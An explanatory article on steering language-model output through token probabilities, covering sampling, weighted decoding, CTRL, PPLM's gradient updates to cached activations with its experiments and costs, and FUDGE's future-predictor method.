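# Steering text generation through token probabilities: PPLM, FUDGE and the model access they need

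## Language models, token probabilities and early attempts at control

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to write text with a chosen attribute, such as a topic, sentiment or metre. A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. We can control the output by training the model again, or by leaving the weights alone and changing the next-word probabilities as the model writes.

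Two methods made the second approach well known. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers a model by adjusting its internal state. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced a method that adjusts only the model's output probabilities. Both address a problem that earlier work had left unsolved and that starts with how a model produces text.

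### From logits to text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the text so far, the prefix, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

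Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. Lowering T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it flattens the distribution.

Suppose the prefix is "The film was" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The last column of the table shows the result of adding 2 to the logit of "superb" and leaving the other two logits unchanged.

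| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability after adding 2 to "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 2 | 66.5% | 42.2% |
| dull | 1 | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| superb | 0 | 9.0% | 42.2% |

Adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's share by e², about 7.4, and the softmax then rescales all three shares to total 1. "Superb" goes from the least likely token to tying with "long" as the most likely. The shares of the other two tokens shrink by the same factor, so "long" stays about 2.7 times as likely as "dull". Nothing inside the model has changed. This arithmetic is the basis of logit steering, which changes next-token scores during generation to favour an attribute.

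The program running the model picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text, p(x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Always choosing the most probable token, or searching for the most probable whole passage, works badly in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced that year, continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one, ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling directly from the model's distribution produced incoherent text with little connection to the story.

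Holtzman and colleagues traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but whose probabilities add up. In their 2023 tutorial, *Generating Text from Language Models*, Amini, Cotterell and colleagues calculate that if the tail holds only 0.1% of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has about an 18% chance of containing at least one token from it. One such token can derail the text that follows, because the model was not trained on mistakes of that kind.

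The usual remedy is to exclude the least likely tokens. In top-k sampling, the program keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used k = 10 in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* and found it much better than beam search for stories. A fixed k suits some prefixes badly, because the number of reasonable continuations can range from one to hundreds. Nucleus sampling, proposed by Holtzman and colleagues, instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, so the set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token is one that could really occur there.

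The result also depends on whether the program truncates before or after steering. With k = 2, truncating first would delete "superb" from the example above, so a bonus could no longer raise its probability. If the program adds the bonus first, it deletes "dull" instead.

### The target: p(x|a)

Temperature and truncation improve text in general, but they don't make it more cheerful or more about physics. Amini and colleagues point out that a plain language model has no built-in way to direct generation towards a particular concept.

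Write x for a text and a for an attribute. The model supplies p(x), the probability of the text. The user wants samples from p(x|a), the distribution over texts given that they have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x|a) = p(x) p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the same for every text and only scales the result, so the rule usually appears as p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". The existing model provides p(x), including the fluency it gained from expensive training. An attribute model, which can be a classifier or a word list, estimates p(a|x), the probability that a given text has the attribute. This is an ordinary classification problem, and Amini and colleagues argue that an attribute model is easier to build than a new distribution over all possible strings.

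Since a model writes one token at a time, steering needs the rule in a token-by-token version:

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁…xₜ)

In the film example, let a be "this will be a favourable review", and suppose a classifier puts the probability of a at 30% after "long", 5% after "dull" and 95% after "superb". Multiplying these by the model's own probabilities and rescaling gives 67%, 4% and 29%. "Dull" nearly disappears, while "long" remains the most likely because it was likely to begin with and a long film can still be good. Multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding the logarithm of the classifier's probability to each token's logit. Bayes' rule therefore determines how much to add for each token, whereas the 2 in the table was arbitrary. The difficulty now lies in the classifier, which has to judge an unfinished text.

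Rejection sampling generates ordinary texts and discards those without the attribute. It draws from p(x|a) exactly if the attribute is judged reliably, but Yang and Klein note that it may be highly inefficient. When Dathathri and colleagues had people judge samples from unsteered GPT-2, 11.1% were on the requested topic, so rejection sampling would generate about nine texts for each one kept. For an attribute that appears once in ten thousand texts, it would generate about ten thousand for each one kept, which is impractical.

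### Three levels of access

Which of these calculations a user can carry out depends on how much of the model is within reach.

PPLM needs white-box access to a language model, which means access to its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) and its gradients (how a small change in any of those numbers would change the result).

Logit access, often called grey-box access, means being able to read the next-token scores at every step and change them before sampling, without seeing the model's internals. Adding 2 to the score for "superb" requires only this access, as does FUDGE.

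With text-only access, often called black-box access, a user can only send a prompt and read the reply. Rejection sampling is still possible because it only requires reading finished texts.

### Retraining the model

The direct way to obtain p(x|a) is to train a model that represents it. Fine-tuning does this by training an existing model further on suitable examples. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it suggested fine-tuning on Amazon reviews as a way to write reviews with a given star rating and product category.

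*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (September 2019) describes a version of GPT‑2 that OpenAI trained on human judgements. Training took about 5,000 human labels for style tasks and 60,000 for summarization. In the summarization tasks, labellers preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source, so the model learned to copy.

Besides requiring labels, fine-tuning may have to be repeated for each attribute a user wants. Yang and Klein also point out that the fine-tuning data differ from the original training data in many ways besides the attribute, and that the model picks up those differences too. A model fine-tuned on positive restaurant reviews, for example, would be likely to write about restaurants as well as sound positive.

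In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce built control into a language model's training. They trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters (weights), from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. The model learned p(x|c), the probability of a text given its code, and the user supplies the code when generating text. Given the opening "A knife", the code Horror produces text about a scream and a spider, while Reviews produces "is a tool and this one does the job well".

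The codes can specify more than genre. A star rating can follow the Reviews code, and a web address can itself serve as a code. Keskar and colleagues gave the model an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The model wrote a story about George W. Bush when the address was dated 2007, Obama when it was dated 2014 and Trump when it was dated 2018.

All of this required almost no annotation, because the codes were already present in the structure of the data. Training, however, took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised TPU chips. The set of codes was also fixed once training ended. Users could combine codes in new ways, but controlling an attribute that no code or combination of codes matched required training the model again.

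### Weighted decoding

Weighted decoding leaves the model as it is and adds a term to the score of each candidate word. An early system of this kind was a poetry generator. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, extended a poem by choosing words according to

score(w) = score of the poem so far + log p(w) + Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(w)

where each fᵢ measures some feature of the word w and each wᵢ is a weight. There were eight features, among them sentiment, alliteration, word length, repetition and cursing. Users could also list words to encourage, which received a bonus of 5, or to discourage, which received a penalty of 5. Because these are logarithms, 5 is a great deal: it multiplies a word's odds by about 148, and in the film example it would take "superb" from 9% to 94%.

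The sliders worked as intended. When a user asked for more positive sentiment, "A lonely part of you and me tonight" became "A lovely dream of you and me tonight". Users rated at least one adjusted poem above the default in 71% of 62 test sessions. But poetry was a forgiving test, and a separate mechanism enforced metre and rhyme by ruling out every word that would break the pattern.

Later accounts often group this work with *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018), which has the same additive form but a different kind of bonus. Four trained classifiers scored the whole continuation so far for repetition, contradiction, relevance to the context and word choice, and the system learned how much weight to give each score. Human judges preferred its continuations of novels to those of the unassisted language model by 47% to 32%, with the rest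 ties, and the figures for hotel reviews were nearly identical. Changing scores during generation therefore need not damage the text. However, these classifiers measured qualities of good writing, whereas an attribute such as a topic or a mood may conflict with what the model would otherwise write.

The most careful study of that conflict is *What makes a good conversation?* by See, Roller and colleagues (2019). They tried to make a small chat model's replies less generic by giving a bonus to rare words. The model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates the transformers behind GPT-2 and CTRL. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version and rated it from 1 to 4. Word rarity in the table runs from 0 to 1, and the human-written replies in their data averaged 0.212.

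| Weight on rare words | Word rarity | Fluency | Making sense | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.177 | 3.66 | 3.68 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 3.65 | 3.63 | 2.99 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 2.67 | 2.91 | 2.40 |

At a weight of 4, the model matched human vocabulary with almost no loss of quality, but at 8 its output became incoherent. The change could be abrupt in individual replies. For a partner who was studying law, the model produced a sensible question at weight 3 about how long they had been studying, but at weight 7 it produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". The weight at which replies stopped making sense also varied between conversations, so no single setting gave strong control while reliably keeping replies coherent.

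Dathathri and colleagues summarised this study as finding that weighted decoding often sacrifices fluency and coherence, but its ratings support this only when the weight is high. In their own trial of weighted decoding on GPT-2, fluency stayed close to that of the unsteered model for both topic and sentiment, but control was weak. Annotators judged 35.7% of the steered texts to be on topic, compared with 11.1% without steering. For sentiment, the success rate was 18.9% with steering and 19.3% without.

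Weighted decoding is hard to control partly because its bonus attaches to individual words. See and colleagues tried to make their model ask more questions by favouring words such as "how" and "what". A high weight could produce "What???????", and a negative one penalised ordinary statements like "I'm learning how to knit". They had better results from conditional training, which works like CTRL on a small scale. They fine-tuned the model with an extra input stating how often to ask questions, and could then set the rate anywhere from 1.4% to 97.7%. But conditional training required retraining and labelled examples, and it failed to teach the model to stay on its partner's subject, which weighted decoding could at least force. Word lists are also limited because, as Dathathri and colleagues observed, raising the probability of the listed words does nothing for related words outside the list.

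By late 2019, reliable control required retraining the model. Adjusting the probabilities of listed words took less computation, but the effect was either too weak to notice or strong enough to garble the sentence. Nobody yet had a way to steer an already trained model towards an attribute that a word list can't capture and still get readable text.

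## PPLM: steering by gradients through the model's activations (2019)

Dathathri and colleagues at Uber AI released PPLM in December 2019 to steer a trained language model without retraining it. PPLM keeps the target given by Bayes' rule, p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x), with GPT-2 supplying p(x) and a very small attribute model supplying p(a|x). It changes the activations GPT-2 has computed from the prefix, and GPT-2 then produces new token scores from them, whereas weighted decoding adds a bonus directly to the scores of favoured tokens. The idea came from image generation, where researchers had steered a generator with gradients from a separate classifier.

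### One step of generation

GPT-2 is a transformer, which processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much weight each should have, then combines their values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so software normally caches them instead of recomputing them. Dathathri and colleagues call this cache H. Earlier text influences later predictions only through H, so PPLM edits only H.

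Suppose the prefix is "The potato" and the wanted attribute is the topic of science. To choose the next token, the program goes through these steps:

1. It runs the model forward as usual and obtains the ordinary next-token distribution, p.
2. The attribute model turns the result into a score, log p(a|x), for how scientific the text is likely to be.
3. The program works backwards through the model and computes the gradient of that score, which gives, for every number in the cache, how much a small change would raise the score.
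4. It takes a small step in that direction and stores the change as ΔH, which starts at zero. It repeats the scoring and updating between 3 and 10 times.
5. It runs the model forward again with H + ΔH in place of H. This produces new logits and a new distribution, p̃.
6. It merges p̃ with the original p, keeps the ten most likely tokens and samples one of them.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

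where ∇ is the gradient with respect to ΔH and ‖·‖ is its length, which the program computes separately for each layer. The step size α sets the strength of control. The exponent γ determines how far the size of the gradient matters. At γ = 1, the value used for sentiment, every step has length α however large or small the gradient is. At γ = 1.5, the value used for topics, a large gradient leads to a shorter step.

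PPLM changes the model's stored activations for the prefix without changing the words themselves. Dathathri and colleagues call these edits "gradual reinterpretations of the past". For example, the model continues "The potato" as if the text so far had been a little more scientific than it was.

PPLM changes the logits only by changing the activations. To run it, a user must be able to write to the cache and compute gradients through the model's weights, even though the weights stay fixed. Logit access alone is not enough, because steps 3 to 5 take place inside the model. The common criticism that steering needs access to model internals is therefore correct about PPLM, though not about weighted decoding or FUDGE.

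### Protecting fluency

Without safeguards, the updates soon ruin the text, because they change the cache to maximize the attribute score, and a small classifier can give nonsense a high score. PPLM has two safeguards, both of which keep the steered model close to the original.

One is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The program subtracts a multiple of the divergence between p̃ and p from the attribute score before taking the gradient. Each update is then directed toward making the text more scientific without moving the next-token distribution too far. Dathathri and colleagues found that multiplying the divergence by 0.01 worked for most tasks.

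The other safeguard applies at the moment of sampling. The program draws the token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

p_final ∝ p̃^g · p^(1−g)

PPLM's last stage takes a geometric mean of the steered and original probabilities, weighted by g, which is equivalent to taking a weighted average of their logits. At g = 1 only the steered distribution counts, and at g = 0 only the original. Values between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. If g = 0.9 and steering has raised a token's probability to 40%, the combined value before rescaling is about 0.28 when the token's original probability was 1%, but about 0.11 when it was one in a million. Tokens to which the original model gave almost no probability therefore lose much of what they gained from steering.

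### Word lists and classifiers

The simpler of PPLM's two kinds of attribute model is a bag of words, an unordered list of terms associated with a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log (Σᵢ p[wᵢ])

A word list needs no training. Dathathri and colleagues took theirs from an educational website. The science list has 48 entries, from "astronomy" to "weigh", and the space list has 18. A passage about science should contain some of these words but not consist entirely of them, so the program takes smaller steps at points where a listed word would be unlikely to fit. It also edits the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens, which made the text more fluent.

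When PPLM changed the activations to make listed words more probable, related words outside the list also became more probable. Given the opening "The issue focused" and the science list, PPLM wrote about a question that had "puzzled many philosophers". That phrase came before "laws", the first word from the list to appear in the text. Weighted decoding with the same list cannot produce this effect.

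Many attributes, such as sentiment, are hard to reduce to a list. For these, PPLM uses a discriminator, a classifier with a single layer and about 1,000 parameters per attribute, against 345 million in the version of GPT-2 that it steers. It reads the average of GPT-2's final-layer outputs over the tokens of a text. Its score during generation is

log p(a|x) = log f(o₁…oₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₂)

where f is the discriminator's probability for the attribute, o₁…oₜ₊₁ are the model's outputs for the text so far, and oₜ₊₂ is its output after reading the next token.

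The program has not yet chosen that next token, and a random choice has no gradient. PPLM therefore feeds the model a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, each weighted by its current probability. In the earlier film example, the input would be about two-thirds "long", a quarter "dull" and the rest "superb". Such blends did not appear in the model's training, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They preferred it to two standard alternatives that would have made the updates converge more slowly.

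The discriminator evaluates only one token ahead. It was trained on complete sentences, but during generation it scores the unfinished text plus one blended token, and the updates push that score as far toward positive as possible. Dathathri and colleagues call this approach greedy. PPLM does not estimate how a sentence will end, whereas FUDGE has a classifier trained to do so.

Users can combine attribute models and set the strength of each, but combining too many can make the text incoherent. For example, with word lists for winter, politics and kitchens and a discriminator for positive sentiment, PPLM wrote a passage that began with Vladimir Putin signing a law on state oil companies and continued with advice about delicious frozen food.

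### Topic and sentiment experiments

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on seven topics, using 20 openings such as "In summary" and "The relationship". They generated three samples for each combination of topic and opening, or 420 texts for each version of the system. For sentiment, they used 15 openings, including "The chicken" and "The year is 1910.", and generated 45 samples each for positive and negative. The sentiment discriminator was trained on film reviews, so most of these openings were outside the domain of its training data.

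The PPLM paper compares four versions of the system to separate the effect of the activation updates from that of reranking. In reranking, the program generates ten texts, discards repetitive ones and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest. This works with or without changes to the activations. Nine professional annotators compared texts in pairs for relevance, where they could also answer "both" or "neither", and rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5. Three annotators judged each pair.

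| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Activation updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The PPLM paper's main text swaps the first two topic figures, but its results for individual topics match the order given here.

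For topics, nearly all of the improvement in control came from the updates. Reranking can only choose among texts the model generates, and a batch of ten often contains nothing about religion or space. The updates lowered fluency by about 0.2 points, and reranking recovered over half of that loss.

For sentiment, by contrast, reranking ordinary GPT-2 texts was slightly more successful than updating the activations. Reranking also slightly improved fluency, whereas the updates lowered it by 0.75 points. Combining the two worked best, producing the wanted sentiment in 73.7% of texts. Negative texts are common enough in GPT-2's ordinary output for reranking to find them. Annotators judged 34.8% of unsteered samples negative when the aim was negative text, but only 3.7% positive when the aim was positive text. A third discriminator, trained to recognise clickbait, was even less successful. Annotators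 found the wanted style in 36.3% of unsteered texts and 33.3% of those written with activation updates alone, although adding reranking raised the figure to 60.7%.

In the sentiment test, human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 for unsteered texts to 2.79 after the activation updates, while perplexity, the automatic measure of fluency, barely changed (42.1 to 41.8).

The full version of PPLM performed about as well as CTRL, which Salesforce had trained from scratch with control codes. On the five topics for which CTRL had a matching code, annotators judged 56.0% of PPLM's texts and 50.0% of CTRL's to be on topic, and fluency was almost identical. On sentiment, CTRL led by 76.7% to 70.0%, and its texts were more fluent. The near tie was a strong result for PPLM because it did not require training a language model, and the GPT-2 model it steered was less than a quarter of CTRL's size.

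However, the percentages depend on the comparison. With the same settings, PPLM scored 73.7% for sentiment in the test of the four versions, 70.0% when compared with CTRL and 61.1% when compared with weighted decoding, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

The step size controlled the strength of the steering, within limits. Dathathri and colleagues used PPLM to continue the prompt "The potato" with the science word list at nine step sizes. At 0.0001, the text was an ordinary description of a vegetable. At 0.01, the usual setting for topics, it cited researchers at Johns Hopkins University, and at 0.04 it discussed electrons and chemical bonds. At 0.05, it broke down after one sentence into repetitions of the word "experiment". Updating the activations for only the first 20 tokens prevented this kind of repetition in other samples. Unlikely pairings, such as pizza and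 religion, needed two or three times the usual step size, which brought them closer to collapse. One text about pizza and space used the word "space" so often that its only sentence stopped making sense.

The team also used PPLM to produce short stories with a clear beginning, middle and end. That structure came from a skeleton of fixed phrases supplied by people ("Once upon a time", "Every day", "But, one day" and so on), and PPLM filled the gaps between them.

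### Detoxification

To reduce toxic output, Dathathri and colleagues trained a discriminator on a public dataset of comments labelled for toxicity and moved the activations away from the toxic class. They did not use reranking, so the results reflect the activation updates alone. Four volunteers labelled each text as toxic or not.

Half of the test used adversarial triggers, strings of apparently random words that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Steering reduced toxicity for each of the ten triggers, and the total number of toxic samples fell from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%).

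The other half used ordinary prompts, each consisting of the name of one group of people:

| Prompt | Toxic texts before | Toxic texts after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 5 of 50 (10%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 6 of 50 (12%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.36 |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and for one prompt the rate went up. Dathathri and colleagues wrote that the method works well on both kinds of prompt, but their data support this only for the triggers. With 50 samples per prompt and so few toxic texts without steering, the test could have detected only a very large improvement.

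The result for the triggers may also be weaker evidence about toxicity than it seems. Each trigger exploits the exact behaviour of the unmodified model, so almost any change to the activations might weaken it. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have shown whether this was the case, but the experiment compared PPLM only with unsteered GPT-2.

### Activations or output probabilities?

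Dathathri and colleagues concluded from their topic results that, in general, shifting meaning in the activations is more effective than reweighting the output distribution directly. If they were right, methods without white-box access would offer less control.

They based this partly on topic accuracy, which the updates raised by 35.8 percentage points and reranking by only 4.7. But reranking selects among finished texts without changing the next-token probabilities, so its small gain is weak evidence about methods that do change them. For sentiment, reranking also did at least as well as the updates.

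The comparison with weighted decoding is more relevant. PPLM scored 47.8% against 35.7% on topics and 61.1% against 18.9% on sentiment. However, weighted decoding was a simple baseline. For topics, it multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11, whatever the context. For sentiment, it multiplied each token's probability by the discriminator's score, with no way to adjust the strength, whereas PPLM had several adjustable settings. Even so, weighted decoding seems to have done better on two of the seven topics. Annotators judged 63.3% of its legal texts and 33.3% of its military texts to be on topic, compared with 40.6% and 27.2% for PPLM in the separate test of the four versions.

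*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii et al., 2020), which shares two authors with the PPLM paper, repeated the comparison on more equal terms. It steered DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit conversations, towards six attributes such as sport, business and negative sentiment. Every method generated ten candidate replies and kept the one the attribute model scored highest, so reranking could not explain a difference between them. An independent classifier found the wanted attribute in 32.9% of replies from DialoGPT alone, 34.5% from weighted decoding and 49.5% from PPLM. PPLM's replies also had lower perplexity than those from weighted decoding (45.9 against 53.0). Human annotators judged that PPLM showed the attribute better in 61.5% of comparisons with weighted decoding, but their judgements of how human the replies sounded did not differ significantly.

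Tsai, Oraby and colleagues at Amazon and Berkeley (2021) reached the opposite result in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, where replies had to convey particular facts, such as a restaurant's name and city, in a chosen style. Weighted decoding with beam search gave the best overall accuracy for styles such as formality and empathy. PPLM tended to produce ungrammatical or repetitive text unless carefully tuned. The researchers suggest that a system has less freedom to change its style when it must convey exact content than when it continues a story, and that methods separating content from style work better.

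PPLM also lost its lead over output reweighting when the reweighting used a better classifier. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a smaller language model to adjust GPT-2's next-token probabilities, and human raters judged its control of sentiment slightly stronger than PPLM's. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the original one: PPLM usually beat simple forms of weighted decoding, and the quality of the attribute model mattered at least as much as where the steering took effect.

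### Speed

Every update requires a backward pass through the whole model, and PPLM makes several updates for every token. Krause and colleagues timed it on the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and ten updates per token. The unsteered model took 0.060 seconds per token and PPLM took 3.116, about 52 times as long. At that rate, a text of 256 tokens takes more than 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds.

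A rough calculation explains most of the gap. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) puts the extra computation for each update at three times that of an ordinary forward pass, because a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one and the model must then run forward again. Ten updates bring the total to about 31 times the normal computation, before any software overhead.

Madotto and colleagues measured a far longer delay in their chat system, 148.5 seconds per token on one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card. At that speed, a 20-token reply would take almost 50 minutes. The two tests used different hardware, models and settings, so their timings are not directly comparable, but both are too slow for a live conversation.

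They solved this by running PPLM in advance to generate replies with each attribute, then training adapters on those replies. An adapter is a small module inserted into each layer of a model whose original weights stay fixed. Here, each attribute's adapter added less than 1.5% more parameters. The adapters took 0.123 seconds per token and outperformed PPLM, producing the wanted attribute in 70.0% of replies, although the wording was less varied. Each new attribute again required training, which gave up part of PPLM's original appeal.

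Later work still edits activations but doesn't compute new gradients for every token. Belitsky and Mirza (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, change the cached keys and values once, before the model starts to write, and use this to make small models reason in explicit steps. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, use gradients to find the tokens that most influence a model's preference for good answers over bad ones, then use those tokens to build a fixed direction for shifting the activations. Their method raised the accuracy of the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B on a test of truthful answers by 13.22%. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method that scales up cached keys to make a model follow instructions more closely. All three methods still need white-box access.

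### Tuning and text quality

In 2022, researchers tried to reproduce PPLM's published examples for *PPLM Revisited*, an ICLR Blog Track post, and found that PPLM needed careful tuning to produce usable results. They ran the original code with the opening "The potato" and the military word list. With the settings unchanged, only one of three texts contained a military word, and that text seemed to be more about cooking than war. After they increased the step size and the KL penalty, as the original team recommended, all three texts contained military words, but none connected them sensibly with potatoes. The version of the code on GitHub gave no better results.

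They then tested 400 random combinations of four settings: the step size, the KL penalty, the weight g in the geometric mean and the number of tokens after which the updates stop. For each combination they generated five short texts for each of 31 pairings of an opening and a word list. Higher values of all four settings went with lower perplexity, which should mean more fluent text. But a lower step size and a lower g produced more varied wording, so no setting was best for both fluency and variety. Part of the reason may be that repeated words are easy for a language model to predict, so repetitive text gets a good perplexity score without being well written.

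Madotto and colleagues had found similar limits in dialogue. When both the step size and the number of updates were high, replies turned into strings of loosely related words, such as "bliss gaming merry great". The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the intended sentiment was narrower for negative sentiment than for positive. DialoGPT's developers had filtered offensive conversations out of its training data, so PPLM had to move the model further from its normal behaviour to make replies negative.

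The word lists were also less effective than a well-chosen opening. The ICLR Blog Track researchers ran PPLM with their own list of 50 machine-learning terms and no prompt. The texts sounded technical but were not about machine learning. A single opening sentence, "The model is trained on the Iris dataset.", kept GPT-2 on the subject without steering. A list of question words produced no questions, but starting the text with "What" usually did. The researchers judged these outputs by reading examples and did not count successes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

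Part of the weakness comes from the formula for a bag of words. Because the score is the logarithm of a sum, each word influences the gradient in proportion to its share of the bag's current probability. If "sport" has 90% of the bag's probability, it gets 90% of the weight in the gradient. The researchers tested this with a bag containing "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the texts were about sport. Giving each word its own weight in the sum, with higher weights for rarer words, moved the output back towards technical subjects.

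Their last experiment tested whether a word list could make text easier to read. They steered GPT-2 towards the 1,000 most common English words, using 25 openings from "A rope is" to "Convex optimization is". The share of words from the list rose from 61% to 79%, but the texts were no simpler by standard measures of readability. Two measures improved slightly and two became slightly worse. One of the two that worsened was the Gunning-Fog index, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, which rose from 10.6 to 11.7. Common words can still form long and complicated sentences, and the list contained no information about sentence length. When the researchers increased the step size, they got sentences starting with lower-case letters, because every word on the list was in lower case.

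PPLM cannot revise text it has already generated, and a better attribute model would not change that. It changes how the model represents earlier tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* that a method working from left to right cannot go back and repair a mistake.

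## FUDGE: steering by predicting the finished text (2021)

Generated tokens can't be changed later, so it helps to know how a text is likely to turn out before choosing the next token. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) uses a future predictor, a classifier that takes an unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the wanted attribute. Yang and Klein, at the University of California, Berkeley, combined this estimate with the next-token probabilities of the base model, the model being steered.

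### One step of generation

Let a stand for "the finished text has the attribute". Given a prefix x₁…xₜ₋₁, probability theory offers two expressions for the chance that xₜ comes next and a also turns out true:

P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(a | x₁…xₜ) = P(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a)

Dividing both sides by P(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁) gives the distribution that FUDGE needs:

P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) = P(a | x₁…xₜ) · P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / P(a | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

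The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program can ignore it and rescale the products to sum to 1. The base model supplies P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) and the future predictor supplies P(a | x₁…xₜ). With a perfect predictor, repeating this step would sample texts exactly from p(x|a).

Suppose the prefix is "Do you", the wanted attribute is formality and there are three candidates:

| Next token | Base probability | Predicted chance that the finished text is formal | Product | Probability after steering |
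|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| need | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| prefer | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The products total 0.30, which is the missing denominator, the probability that an unsteered continuation of "Do you" ends up formal. Steering triples the probability of "prefer", but "want" is still more likely because the base model gives it six times the probability of "prefer", and the predictor's estimate of a formal result is only 4.5 times as high for "prefer" as for "want". Sampling will now produce "prefer" three times in ten, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, will still produce "want".

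A user who wants stronger control can raise the predictor's probabilities to a power. In this example, squaring them increases "prefer" to 61% and reduces "want" to 18%. Yang and Klein call this adjustment trivial, but they left it out of their poetry and translation experiments because the result no longer follows Bayes' rule.

The predictor has to evaluate the prefix once for each candidate token, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. FUDGE therefore scores only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest and discards the rest. In the topic experiment described below, reducing the number to 100 lowered the main measure of control from 0.59 to 0.54, while doubling it to 400 raised the measure only to 0.61.

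Much harsher pruning does limit control. In *Replication Study*, Goel and Maladkar of the University of Texas at Austin reimplemented FUDGE to write restaurant descriptions and scored only 20 candidate tokens. Increasing the control strength beyond a certain point made no difference, because the word they needed was often not among the 20. But Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), who scored 50 candidates in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, suspect that pruning kept their output fluent at high strengths, because the predictor could not promote a token to which the base model gave a very low probability.

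### Training the future predictor

Yang and Klein train the predictor on labelled texts, giving every prefix of a text the label of the whole. If "I would prefer to wait" is labelled formal, then "I", "I would" and "I would prefer" also become formal examples.

Many informal sentences also begin with "I", so the same prefix appears in the training data with opposite labels. This helps the classifier learn probabilities because it is trained on cross-entropy, a penalty that is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual share of examples with the attribute. If 30% of the texts that start with a prefix are formal, the best prediction for it is 0.3. Longer prefixes leave less uncertainty about the finished text, so the predictions move towards 0 or 1.

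The predictor runs up to 200 times for every token, so it has to be small. Yang and Klein mostly used three-layer LSTMs. The predictor's exact design made little difference. A simpler, more uniform architecture scored 39% on their poetry task, compared with 44% for the original, and did slightly better than the original on topics.

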